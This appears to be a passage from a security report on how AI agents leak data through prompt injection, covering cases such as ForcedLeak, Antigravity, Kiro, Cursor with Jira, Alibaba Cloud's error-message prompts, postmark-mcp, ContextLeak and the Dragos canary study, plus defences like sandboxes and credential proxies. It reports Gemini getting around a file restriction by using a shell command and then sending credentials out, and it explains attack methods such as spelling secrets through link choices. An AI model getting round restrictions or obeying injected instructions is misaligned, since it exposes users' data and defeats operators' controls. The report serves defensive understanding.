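The list of domains doesn't apply to Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools, which bypass the virtual machine's network limits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls this "documented but easy to miss". A company that has restricted the virtual machine still has to restrict or switch off those tools separately.

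### Trusted domains and trusted recipients

The recipient of a request is whoever can read the data once it arrives, which may not be the domain's owner. On a company's own internal site, the recipient is usually the owner. The recipient can be someone else on any site that lets members of the public open an account, create a form or have the site fetch another address. Many of the largest and most reputable sites allow at least one of these.

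The January 2026 leak from the email assistant Superhuman AI went through docs.google.com, a domain that Superhuman had allowed. Google owns the domain, but anyone can make a form there and read the entries. A few months earlier, Salesforce's advice on Trusted URLs had given forms.google.com as an example of an address a customer might need to add. A company that allows a whole domain like this so that its agent can use one feedback form also lets the agent send data to any form a stranger has made there.

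| Permitted domain | Who could receive data through it | What a check on the recipient would examine |
|---|---|---|
| my-salesforce-cms.com (ForcedLeak) | Whoever registered the lapsed name | The domain's current owner |
| Anthropic's API domain (Claude Cowork) | Any customer with an API key | The key in the request |
| docs.google.com (Superhuman) | Anyone who had made a form | The form's full address |
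| A Microsoft Teams domain (EchoLeak) | The owner of any site that the preview service would fetch from | The second address, inside the request |

A network filter between the agent and the internet usually can't make most of these checks. Web connections are normally encrypted, so the filter can usually read the domain but not the rest of the address, the key or the contents. To check the recipient, a company needs either a proxy that decrypts the traffic or a rule in the tool that makes the request. In Cowork, for example, software outside the virtual machine could reject any upload to Anthropic that used a key other than the user's own.

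### Claude's rule against composed addresses

Anthropic lets Claude's web fetch tool open an address only if that exact address has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or a search result. When the company released the tool to developers in September 2025, its documentation said that Claude "is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs". The rule doesn't depend on judging sites, and ordinary software enforces it by comparing addresses, so a persuasive email can't override it.

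This blocks the usual theft, in which the agent fetches a page whose address contains Maria's bid price. The attacker can put any address in the newsletter but can't include the price without knowing it. The model has read the price and could write it into an address, but the tool won't open an address that the model has made up. The model could still open the attacker's address exactly as written, but that would tell the attacker only that someone had read the newsletter.

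The rule makes the tool less flexible, because Claude can't guess the address of a company's contact page or change a page number in an address to reach the next page of results. Anthropic acknowledged that some risk remains, and recommended that developers use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

Willison liked the design but pointed out that developers often paste untrusted text, such as a customer's email, into what the model receives as the user's message. The tool then accepts any address in that email as though the user had typed it. Developers can also restrict the tool to a list of permitted domains, but Willison warned that it is tricky to find domains that nobody could use to receive stolen data.

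### Leaking a secret one letter at a time

An attacker who can't get the model to put a secret into a web address can still learn the secret from which addresses the model opens. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul had used this to get personal details out of Claude. At the time, the fetch tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website where he claimed that an AI assistant had to give its user's name to enter. The first page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each link led to a page with another set. Claude spelled out the name by following the links, and Paul's server recorded each one it opened.

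Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from its memory of earlier conversations. The site showed the alphabetical pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would have found nothing odd.

Every address in this attack obeyed the rule, because the attacker's site had supplied it and Claude had copied it exactly. The secret was in the sequence of choices. If all the options are equally likely, one choice among $N$ links reveals

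$$I = \log_2 N$$

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. For 26 links, that is $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits.

The possibilities multiply with each step, so five choices among 26 links can distinguish $26^5 = 11{,}881{,}376$ messages. Maria's bid is a seven-digit number, of which there are fewer than ten million, so five page fetches would be enough to reveal it. The attacker doesn't have to build twelve million pages in advance, because a server can generate each page when Claude requests it.

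Choosing one of 1,000 links on a page reveals about 10 bits, only about twice as much as choosing one of 26. Limiting the number of links wouldn't do much to stop the leak, since even a choice between two reveals one bit. The method is best suited to short secrets such as names, prices and login codes. Spelling out a 3,000-letter email with one link per letter would take 3,000 fetches, and a simple limit on fetches would stop that long before the end.

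Anthropic fixed the tool by stopping it from following links on the pages it fetches. Claude can still open the first page of a site with alphabetical links, but it can't follow those links. The fix also affects legitimate browsing. If Claude is reading a report and the figures are one link away, it can't follow the link, and the user may have to paste the address into the chat.

Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward because, it said, its own staff had already found the problem. The gap was also visible in Anthropic's September 2025 documentation, which listed addresses from earlier fetches among those Claude could open, so the tool was working as documented.

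### OpenAI's check for public addresses

The security company Radware had used the letter-by-letter method against ChatGPT before July, in an attack called ZombieAgent that *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reported in January 2026. OpenAI had restricted which addresses ChatGPT could open in response to an earlier attack. Radware got around the restriction by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. OpenAI then generally stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index.

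On January 28, OpenAI explained that it uses the index because an address that was public before a conversation, and independently of it, is unlikely to contain anything private from that conversation. OpenAI's crawler, a program that finds and records public web pages as a search engine does, has no access to users' chats or accounts. Before an agent loads an address automatically, software checks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If it is there, the agent can load the page or image. If not, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

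In Maria's case, the address ending in her bid price would fail the check even if the attacker's domain were on every company's allowlist, because no crawler would have found that address.

OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wasn't enough, partly because of redirects and partly because people visit far more sites than a list could hold. Frequent false alarms would teach them to click through warnings without reading them. OpenAI's own check has a milder form of this problem, because the index may not include a newly published article or a page behind a private link. A user who sees the warning on several harmless pages may pay less attention to it on a dangerous one.

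The warning is more useful if it shows what data is about to leave. In March 2026, OpenAI said the mechanism, now named Safe Url, detects when information from a conversation would go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and looks for another way to do the task. Safe Url also covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and searches in its Deep Research tool. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before this step because the model's training leads it to refuse.

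OpenAI says the check is meant to prevent an agent from quietly leaking data through the URLs it fetches. It says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is accurate or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. An agent that has followed harmful instructions could still leak data in another way, such as by email.

Data can also leak through addresses that pass the check. Rehberger, who had reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023, reviewed the company's new defence in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. According to a summary on daily.dev, he noted that an attacker could still assign each letter to an address already in the index. The attacker would publish 26 ordinary-looking pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and then have the agent visit them in the order that spells the secret.

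This is harder than Paul's attack on Claude, because the attacker has to publish the pages and get them indexed beforehand. But 26 pages are enough for a message of any length if the agent can visit the same page repeatedly. Rehberger suggested forbidding repeat visits within a session. Each position in the message would then need its own 26 pages, or 520 for a secret of twenty letters. The attack would take more work but still be possible. He also suggested caching, which means saving a copy of a page and having the agent read that copy on later visits. Those visits would send no request to the attacker's server, so the attacker would learn nothing from them.

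### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI went further with caching in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced for organisations on February 13, 2026. According to Tech Digest, ChatGPT browses only cached pages in this mode, and no live requests leave OpenAI's systems. An attacker could still get 26 pages indexed, but the order in which ChatGPT read the cached copies would never reach the attacker's server.

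OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents Lockdown Mode as a trade of some functions for stricter protection. The setting limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or to outside services. Cached pages may be out of date, so it is a poor fit for someone who needs current share prices or train times. Administrators can choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available. Data could leave through any that they keep on, so the protection depends partly on their choices.

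OpenAI at first offered the setting only on its enterprise plans. On June 4, it began extending the setting to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said it was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it for people whose work, position or data puts them at higher risk.

Willison (2026) approved of the design because fixed rules enforce it, rather than an AI system that an attacker could manipulate. He also concluded that ChatGPT in its default settings doesn't protect robustly against a determined attacker. That seems right, and it is consistent with OpenAI's description of its link check as one layer among several. OpenAI says even Lockdown Mode only reduces the risk of exfiltration, as reported in Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026).

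Turning features off protects data only if the setting removes every tool that can send a request. Atlassian's agent Rovo, which works across the company's project-tracking and document software, let organisations disable web search with a setting. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed in August 2026 that the setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens the results. The remaining tool did not block web addresses that Rovo had composed itself, so a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could make Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to an attacker's address and open it without the user's approval.

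An administrator who had disabled web search could reasonably have thought that Rovo could no longer contact outside sites. The user was also unlikely to notice the attack, because the chat, when reopened, showed only the suggested ticket changes. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23, received thanks and a case number, and then heard nothing for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings. Rovo also displayed images from web addresses in its own answers, so removing the fetch tool would not have closed the kind of channel that ForcedLeak had used a year earlier.

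## Google Antigravity and other coding agents on a developer's machine

Coding agents write, run and test software, and many of them work directly on the developer's computer. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agentforce, by contrast, run on their makers' servers, and Claude Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine. A coding agent is usually an ordinary program that the developer starts, so the operating system gives it the same access as the developer to source code, personal files and any passwords stored on the disk.

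The agent also has a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. With it, the agent can run any program on the device or write a new one, whereas an assistant with only tools for searching mail and opening web pages can do only those two things.

Developers' machines also tend to hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to log in to a service. An attacker who gets Maria's bid price from her assistant learns one number, but a coding agent that leaks the key to a company's cloud account lets the attacker log in from anywhere until someone cancels the key.

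### A poisoned guide in Antigravity

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a program for writing code with agents that run on its Gemini models. About a week later, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* demonstrated an attack on it. A developer who wanted to connect an application to Oracle's business software gave Gemini a link to an online guide. Halfway down the page, in one-point type, the guide described a fictitious tool that would help the developer understand the project. To use it, Gemini supposedly had to submit some code and the developer's credentials for Amazon's cloud service.

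The credentials were in a .env file, a text file where programmers commonly keep a project's keys. The project's .gitignore file listed the .env file. Programmers use .gitignore to avoid publishing secrets, because it tells Git, the standard system for recording and sharing versions of code, which files to leave out. Antigravity's default settings also stopped Gemini's file-reading tool from opening any file listed in .gitignore.

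After the restriction blocked its attempt to use the tool, Gemini printed the file with a basic shell command. In its written reasoning, which Willison quotes, the model noticed the restriction and worked out that the shell might get around it. Developers want the same persistence from a coding agent when a test fails or a program is missing.

Gemini next wrote a short script to put the code and credentials into a web address, and told a browser subagent (a helper agent that operates a web browser) to open it. Antigravity only lets this browser open sites on an allowlist, but Google's default list included webhook.site. Anyone can create an address on that site and read every request sent to it, so the credentials appeared in the attacker's log. Unlike ForcedLeak, which depended on a domain that had changed hands, this attack used a site that was working as its owner intended.

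PromptArmor had accepted the recommended settings, under which Gemini decides when to ask for approval of a plan or a command. The attack required the developer to have turned on Antigravity's browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other ways to leak data without them.

### Why the file restriction failed

Antigravity's restriction applied only to the file tool, so other tools could still access the same file. A shell can print a file, copy it under another name or start a program that reads it. Blocking only the command Gemini used would have left many other ways to read the file.

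The browser allowlist had the same weakness. Willison wondered whether the agent could have sent the data with a shell command instead, in which case removing webhook.site from the allowlist would not have stopped it. Atlassian's Rovo failed in a similar way when an administrator's setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opened pages.

A file restriction works only if it is enforced at a point every tool has to pass through. On a developer's device, that point is the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files.

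### What Google did

Google already warned users about data exfiltration when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google knew of the risk, and published the flaw without reporting it first. PromptArmor considered the warning unrealistic because Antigravity's Agent Manager is designed to run several agents in the background while the developer does something else.

According to Willison, Google's public list of known issues included data exfiltration and malicious code execution through prompt injection. Researchers could not claim a reward for reporting these issues, though Google said it was working on fixes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes Google giving the same answer to another report and calling the reported behaviour expected.

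Google built Antigravity on Windsurf, a code editor that it licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found them again in Antigravity, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. One let the agent read the .env file and send its contents out through a page-reading tool without approval. Another leaked data through an image, as EchoLeak had. Antigravity also had no approval step for tools connected through MCP.

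On January 6, 2026, Pillar Security reported a flaw in Antigravity that let an attacker run any code on the device, even in the stricter Secure Mode. Secure Mode did not check calls to one of Antigravity's built-in tools, much as the .gitignore restriction had not covered the shell. Google patched the flaw on February 28 and paid a reward, CyberScoop reports. Google also added a sandbox for shell commands, at first only on macOS and off by default, according to DeepakNess in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*.

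Antigravity still leaked data after these changes. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) describes a web page with instructions in its title field, which a visitor sees only as the name of the browser tab. Antigravity followed the instructions, found a key among the device's settings and put it in the address of an image, which the chat window then loaded. The user had told the agent to do what the page said, so the attack needed more cooperation from the user than PromptArmor's did.

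Antigravity asked the user for permission to generate a "visual debug token", without showing the command or the destination, and the user agreed. An approval step protects people only if ordinary software, not the model, fills in the real command and destination, because a model that is following an attacker's instructions may describe the action misleadingly.

### Tickets, project settings and error messages

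An attacker's text can reach a coding agent through a support ticket, without the developer opening a strange web page. Willison describes an August 2025 attack by Zenity, the company that later published SalesBleed. Many companies connect their support inbox to Jira, a system for tracking programming tasks, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a ticket. Zenity put encoded instructions in such an email. A developer then asked Cursor, a coding agent connected to Jira through MCP, to look at the ticket. At least some of the time, Cursor decoded the instructions, searched the project for an access token and sent it to the attacker's site. Zenity avoided calling the token a secret in the email, because models often refuse requests to steal keys.

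Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to MCP servers that handle trusted content. That advice is hard to follow here because the ticket system belonged to the developer's own company, and reading tickets is part of the job.

The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports the security company Mindgard's work on a flaw in Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Text in a malicious project led Kiro to read sensitive information on the device and write it into the editor's own settings. Another feature of the editor then acted on the changed settings and sent the information to an outside server, so the agent did not have to send anything itself. The attack required the developer to open the project through a particular kind of file and then send the agent any message. Marking the project as untrusted did not prevent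 the attack.

A check on the agent's own network requests would have missed this, because the agent only edited a local file. Amazon fixed the flaw in its January 15, 2026 update, seven months before the August publication. In June it fixed another flaw, with a severity score of 8.8, that let instructions on a web page make Kiro rewrite the list of MCP servers it connects to. Making the editor's settings read-only for the agent would help prevent both attacks.

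Researchers staged all of these attacks. In December 2026, a developer in China came across similar instructions in ordinary use, and they came from a large cloud company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes what happened. The developer's agent had been using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour when some requests began to return errors. Some of these contained a long English text addressed to the AI agent, which asked for:

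- the computer's login name and the developer's email address
- its public network address
- the agent's name and model
- the location of the project's code
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools

The developer sent nothing. He repeated the request with a separate program and confirmed that the reply came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. This makes a tampered copy of the tool unlikely, although he ran the checks only on his own machine and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

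Alibaba Cloud confirmed it had sent the text. It said frequent requests from an agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would have used the details only for security. It promised to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop delivering such measures as prompts. Its explanation does not fully account for the developer also getting the text in reply to a single request, though his earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account or setup. The company has not said whether any agent supplied the data, and nobody has shown that one did.

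The requested details, the agent's instructions and tool list, were less sensitive than a cloud key but would help someone plan an attack. The case also shows that the output of a trusted command can contain a stranger's instructions. A developer who avoided unknown websites and projects would still have received them.

Browser agents create a related risk because they act on websites where the user is already logged in. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's data, but an agent can open both. In October 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published tests of two such agents, which Willison summarises. In Perplexity's browser Comet, a screenshot containing text too faint for a person to notice made the agent look up the user's email address on an account page and send it to another site. In Fellou, asking the agent to visit a test page was enough to make it open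 Gmail and send out the subject line of a recent email. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a different weakness, from July 2026, in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Any other extension could fake a click by the user and make Claude read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Running these agents in a separate browser profile with no logged-in accounts would have given them access to much less data.

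### Sandboxes that the operating system enforces

A sandbox restricts a coding agent through the operating system, a limit that Antigravity lacked. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as of October 2026, when Claude runs a shell command, the operating system limits which files and network addresses the command and any programs it starts can reach. If the developer has made a file unreadable, the command can't print it, copy it or open it from a new script.

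Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it lets commands write mainly to the project folder but read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the developer names the files to protect. Without that step, a command that prints a .env file would still work.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching pages follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox setting that bans reading a file doesn't stop the file tool. Antigravity has the opposite gap, where the restriction applies to the file tool but not to shell commands. Developers using Claude Code can avoid the problem by writing the ban as a permission rule, which applies to both the file tool and the sandbox. To isolate everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

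Some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox, so Claude Code may retry them outside it. Normally the user or an automatic check has to approve the retry. But if a developer has already allowed a command, such as one that downloads web pages, Claude Code can retry it outside the sandbox without further approval. Administrators can switch retries off.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter default for its coding agent, Codex, which runs commands without network access unless the user permits it. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* covers its command-line agent, and its *Environments in managed agents* covers a version of Antigravity's agent that runs on Google's servers.

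| Agent | Network access for commands by default | File access for commands by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | No sites until the user or an automatic check approves them | Reads almost the whole device, writes mainly to the project folder |
| Codex on a developer's device | None | Writes only to the project folder and temporary folders |
| Gemini CLI on macOS, in its default sandbox profile | Unrestricted | Reads widely, writes only to the project folder |
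| Google's hosted Antigravity agent | Unrestricted | Works in a separate sandbox on Google's servers |

### The outbound proxy

A program in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so it has to send each request to a proxy, a small program that runs outside the sandbox on the same device. The proxy checks the requested site's name against the allowlist before it looks up the site's network address and connects. This order also blocks the channel SalesBleed used, because a command in the sandbox can't send a name lookup to an attacker's server.

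The weakness is again the list of permitted sites. Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration, as docs.google.com did for Superhuman. The proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so a program can sometimes name a permitted site when it opens the connection and then request a different one inside the encrypted traffic, a technique known as domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can prevent this.

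Codex has a similar proxy, but the user has to turn it on separately. If the user turns on network access for commands but forgets the proxy, the commands have unrestricted access to the internet. Codex's web search uses cached results by default, much as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile on macOS limits changes to files but not network access. Under such a sandbox, a command can't damage anything outside the project folder, but it can read widely and send what it finds to any site. Anthropic's example is SSH keys, which let a developer log in to other computers. Tighter limits on reading would protect those keys but not the project itself, which the agent has to read to work on it.

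If the sandbox limits the network but not files, the command can't contact the attacker, but it can change a file that another program will run later. For example, a shell runs a startup file each time the developer opens a new window. The command can add a line to that file, and the next shell will run it with the developer's full access and no network limit. The agent could also edit its own settings to give itself more access next time. In the Kiro flaw, which worked similarly, the agent wrote a setting and another part of the editor made the request.

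For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to shell startup files in the project folder, its own settings and the settings of common code editors, even in folders where commands can otherwise write. Codex also makes its own settings folder and Git's records read-only.

A sandbox's list of protected files can be incomplete, and programs outside the sandbox still read much of what an agent writes. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had escaped the sandboxes of leading coding agents in this way. Features outside the sandbox give attackers other routes. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes flaws in the browsers built into five products, including Cursor, Codex and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could use these flaws to steal credentials, read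 local files and get agents to turn off their own safeguards. A sandbox makes theft harder, but a company may still want to monitor its devices for attacks that get past it.

### Credentials that an agent can use but not read

An agent can't leak a key that it never has. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all now document ways to keep the real key out of the agent's environment, which contains a placeholder or no key at all. When a program in the sandbox sends a request to an approved service, a proxy adds the real key on the way out, so the key never enters the model's context or any file that the agent can read.

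In PromptArmor's attack, the address sent to webhook.site would then have contained only a placeholder, which the attacker could not have used to log in. This protection depends on the proxy adding the real key only to requests for sites that are meant to receive it. In Claude Code, the developer can name the sites that may receive each key. If the developer names none, the proxy adds the real key to requests for every site on the allowlist, so an attacker could still get the key if the list included a site like webhook.site.

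A leaked key does less damage if it permits few actions or is valid only briefly. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends giving the program that runs an agent's commands a key that does nothing except connect it to OpenAI's service. The agent can read that key, but a thief would gain little from it. Google's hosted agent can use access tokens that expire, which the developer's software replaces as needed, so a stolen one soon stops working. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available only while a setup script prepares the environment, and OpenAI's software removes them before the agent starts.

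Willison advises developers to give coding agents only credentials for test accounts, with strict spending limits. This is simpler and works with any product. It also helps when an agent publishes a password without any attacker involved, which has happened.

None of these measures protects the source code, because the agent has to read the code to work on it. Protecting the code requires limits on where the agent can send data, and developers weaken those limits each time they approve another site to get a build working.

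## The postmark-mcp email tool: when the tool or service keeps the data

No matter how strictly a company limits where its agent can send data, an email tool has to receive the email, and the model provider has to receive the whole context. If either one keeps a copy or passes it on, the data can reach a stranger even when the agent does its job correctly.

### A hidden copy of every email

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email in bulk. In September 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public library from which programmers install JavaScript software. The package let an AI agent send email through Postmark. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's own GitHub project of the same name, and the package worked.

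Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp had one extra line of code that blind-copied (Bcc) every message to the developer's address. Koi, the security company that found the line, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. MITRE's example of poisoned code uses the same trick.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17, so users had only two days to come to trust the tool. Koi stresses the trust that fifteen clean versions had built, and warns of tools that turn malicious after months of good service. But a developer can publish fifteen versions in an afternoon, so a high version number is poor evidence that anyone has relied on a tool.

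The number of emails the developer received is unknown. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, then guessed that 300 organisations were using the package and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Only the download count was measured, and one organisation can download a package many times.

The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, while copies already on users' machines kept sending him email. The Stack reports that Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not yet put its own MCP server on npm. Postmark told users to remove the package and change any passwords they had sent by email.

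### Why the model and the user missed it

The tool added the developer's address to the email after it received the agent's tool call, then reported success. A model doesn't normally read a tool's code, so nothing in its context showed that the email also went to the developer.

A careful user who approved every email would also have missed the Bcc address, because an approval screen shows the tool call as the model wrote it. The people who received the emails couldn't see the address either. Security software on the device would have detected only a connection to Postmark, the service the company had chosen, because Postmark's servers delivered both copies. The address did appear in the logs of sent mail, where Koi advised users to search for it.

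Checking the tool at installation would not have protected anyone who installed an early version, because a reviewer could have read every line of version 1.0.15 and found nothing wrong. If a setup doesn't specify a version, npm installs the newest one, and the approval carried over to version 1.0.16 because the name was the same. Similarly, Salesforce's allowlist still included a domain after its registration had lapsed.

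### ContextLeak: descriptions that make agents hand over more

The code in postmark-mcp could copy emails because every email passed through it. It didn't receive the rest of the agent's conversation, since a tool gets only its arguments, the inputs that the agent fills in. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool's name and description could lead an agent to put much more into those arguments.

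Researchers trained a language model to write names and descriptions for malicious tools, using trial and error on 800 simulated users. A name and description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool. If the agent chose it, the score rose as the arguments the agent passed to the tool came closer to a full copy of the target text. The finished descriptions looked like ordinary technical documentation and contained no explicit instruction to leak anything.

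To measure a leak, the researchers compared the arguments $A$ with the true text $C$:

$$\mathrm{EDS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(A, C)}{\max(|A|, |C|)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Lev}(A, C)$ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and $|A|$ and $|C|$ are the texts' lengths. An exact copy scores 1. The table gives the results for the earlier conversation between user and agent.

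| Model behind the agent | How often the agent chose the malicious tool | Average match when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training the attack) | 89% | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 77% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 70% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code | 22% | 0.77 |

Agents handed over the user's current request even more completely, but many legitimate tools need the request to work. Leaking an old conversation is more serious because it may have nothing to do with the task.

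The Claude Code result comes from a separate test of 100 tools, with the attack trained on Qwen-3.5-9B. The agent in that test had 20 tools to choose from, while the simulated users in the other tests had only a handful, so the larger choice of tools, as well as the model, may have contributed to the lower rate. Jia and colleagues think that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully, but their evidence is mixed. When the target was the list of installed tools, GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 56%, but their rates were almost equal when the target was conversation history.

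All the tests assume that the user has already installed the tool. In most runs the agent also called it first, before any other tool had returned results. An agent halfway through a job, with customer records already in its context, would have more data to leak, but the experiments didn't test this case.

Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious and 200 harmless tool descriptions, and every detector missed at least 97% of the malicious ones. One was MCPScan, which Ant Group built specifically for MCP tools. MCPScan can also examine a tool's code, but this test used harmless stand-in code. A real malicious tool would have to send the data somewhere, and a code scanner might detect that. The transfer might also look normal, because many legitimate tools send their arguments to their maker's server.

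The researchers also tested three versions of Llama-3-8B trained to resist injections. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, chose the malicious tool in 6 to 10% of cases, against 34 to 67% for the original model. The third gave almost no protection. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the two models having become worse at using tools, but the drop was small. StruQ and SecAlign picked the correct tool 15% and 17% of the time, against 18% for the original. Because the original was already so poor at using tools, these results can't show whether such training would protect a useful agent.

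### The Dragos study: who reads a prompt

The company that runs the model receives more data than any tool does, because the whole context goes to it on every round. Many applications reach the model through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many competing providers, some of which forward them again. Every company on the route can read the full prompt and reply, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a report by the community news site anoni.net.

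The security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts on these routes. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that his team seeded about two million prompts with canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. The tokens included web addresses, passwords and keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and that Moore controlled the systems where any use of it would show up.

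Between July and November 2026, Dragos found intruders stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the largest theft, the intruders took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which together contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The intruders tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to add users of their own. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

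Other prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest reseller, who can keep the prompts by turning on logging. Dragos traced some login attempts to sellers who appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

Automated systems at a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models. They opened addresses in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. On November 24, the Chinese company MiniMax announced that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached outsiders. It switched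 off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed.

### What the bait can prove

Each secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it is strong evidence that a person or program had read that prompt. The secret also identifies the provider Dragos had addressed the prompt to. But we can't tell from this alone which company lost the data, since a router, a reseller, the provider or another firm further along the route could have read the same text. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes work to trace those routes and find where providers forward requests to third parties.

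A login with a stolen key is much stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a web address. A visit may come from a security scanner, as MiniMax said its own did, and Dragos also recorded large US providers opening addresses. Unused bait proves little, because a thief can store prompts for later or ignore the keys in them. Three breached providers is therefore a minimum, and the study can't give an industry-wide rate.

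Several companies have since confirmed some of the findings. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 API endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It said the research had shown no breach of its own systems. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an intruder had downloaded samples kept for software testing, including five of the researchers' decoys.

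A promise not to store prompts doesn't protect them from an intruder who reads them as they arrive. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate break-in on November 8, in which the intruder could have observed requests during processing, including those in the company's confidential mode.

### Which controls would have caught each case

| Control | postmark-mcp | ContextLeak | Leaks at model providers |
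|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Yes, for anyone already on a clean version | No, the tool is malicious from the start | No |
| Signed package | Only if users had insisted on Postmark's signature | No | No |
| Review of tool descriptions | No, the fault was in the code | Scanners missed almost all; a person might ask why the tool needs so much | No |
| Approved registry | Yes, if the reviewer had asked Postmark | Probably, if the reviewer checked what the tool receives | Only by excluding risky resellers |
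| Gateway that logs arguments | No, the tool added the address afterwards | Yes, if someone or something checks the log | No, but it records which secrets to replace |
| Minimum data for each tool | No, the tool needed the whole email | Yes | Reduces the loss |

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. It is safest with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the contents. Pinning gives other people time to find a fault in an update before a team installs it, but it also delays security fixes. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program that connects applications to model providers. According to SQLServerCentral, they were available for about three hours, so a team that waited a day before updating would have avoided both.

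A signature proves who published a package and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the publisher is honest. The author of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 himself. Signatures also offer little protection when an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account. Tracebit describes such an attack on Axios, a common JavaScript library, in which the malicious version came from the legitimate account and automatic updates installed it.

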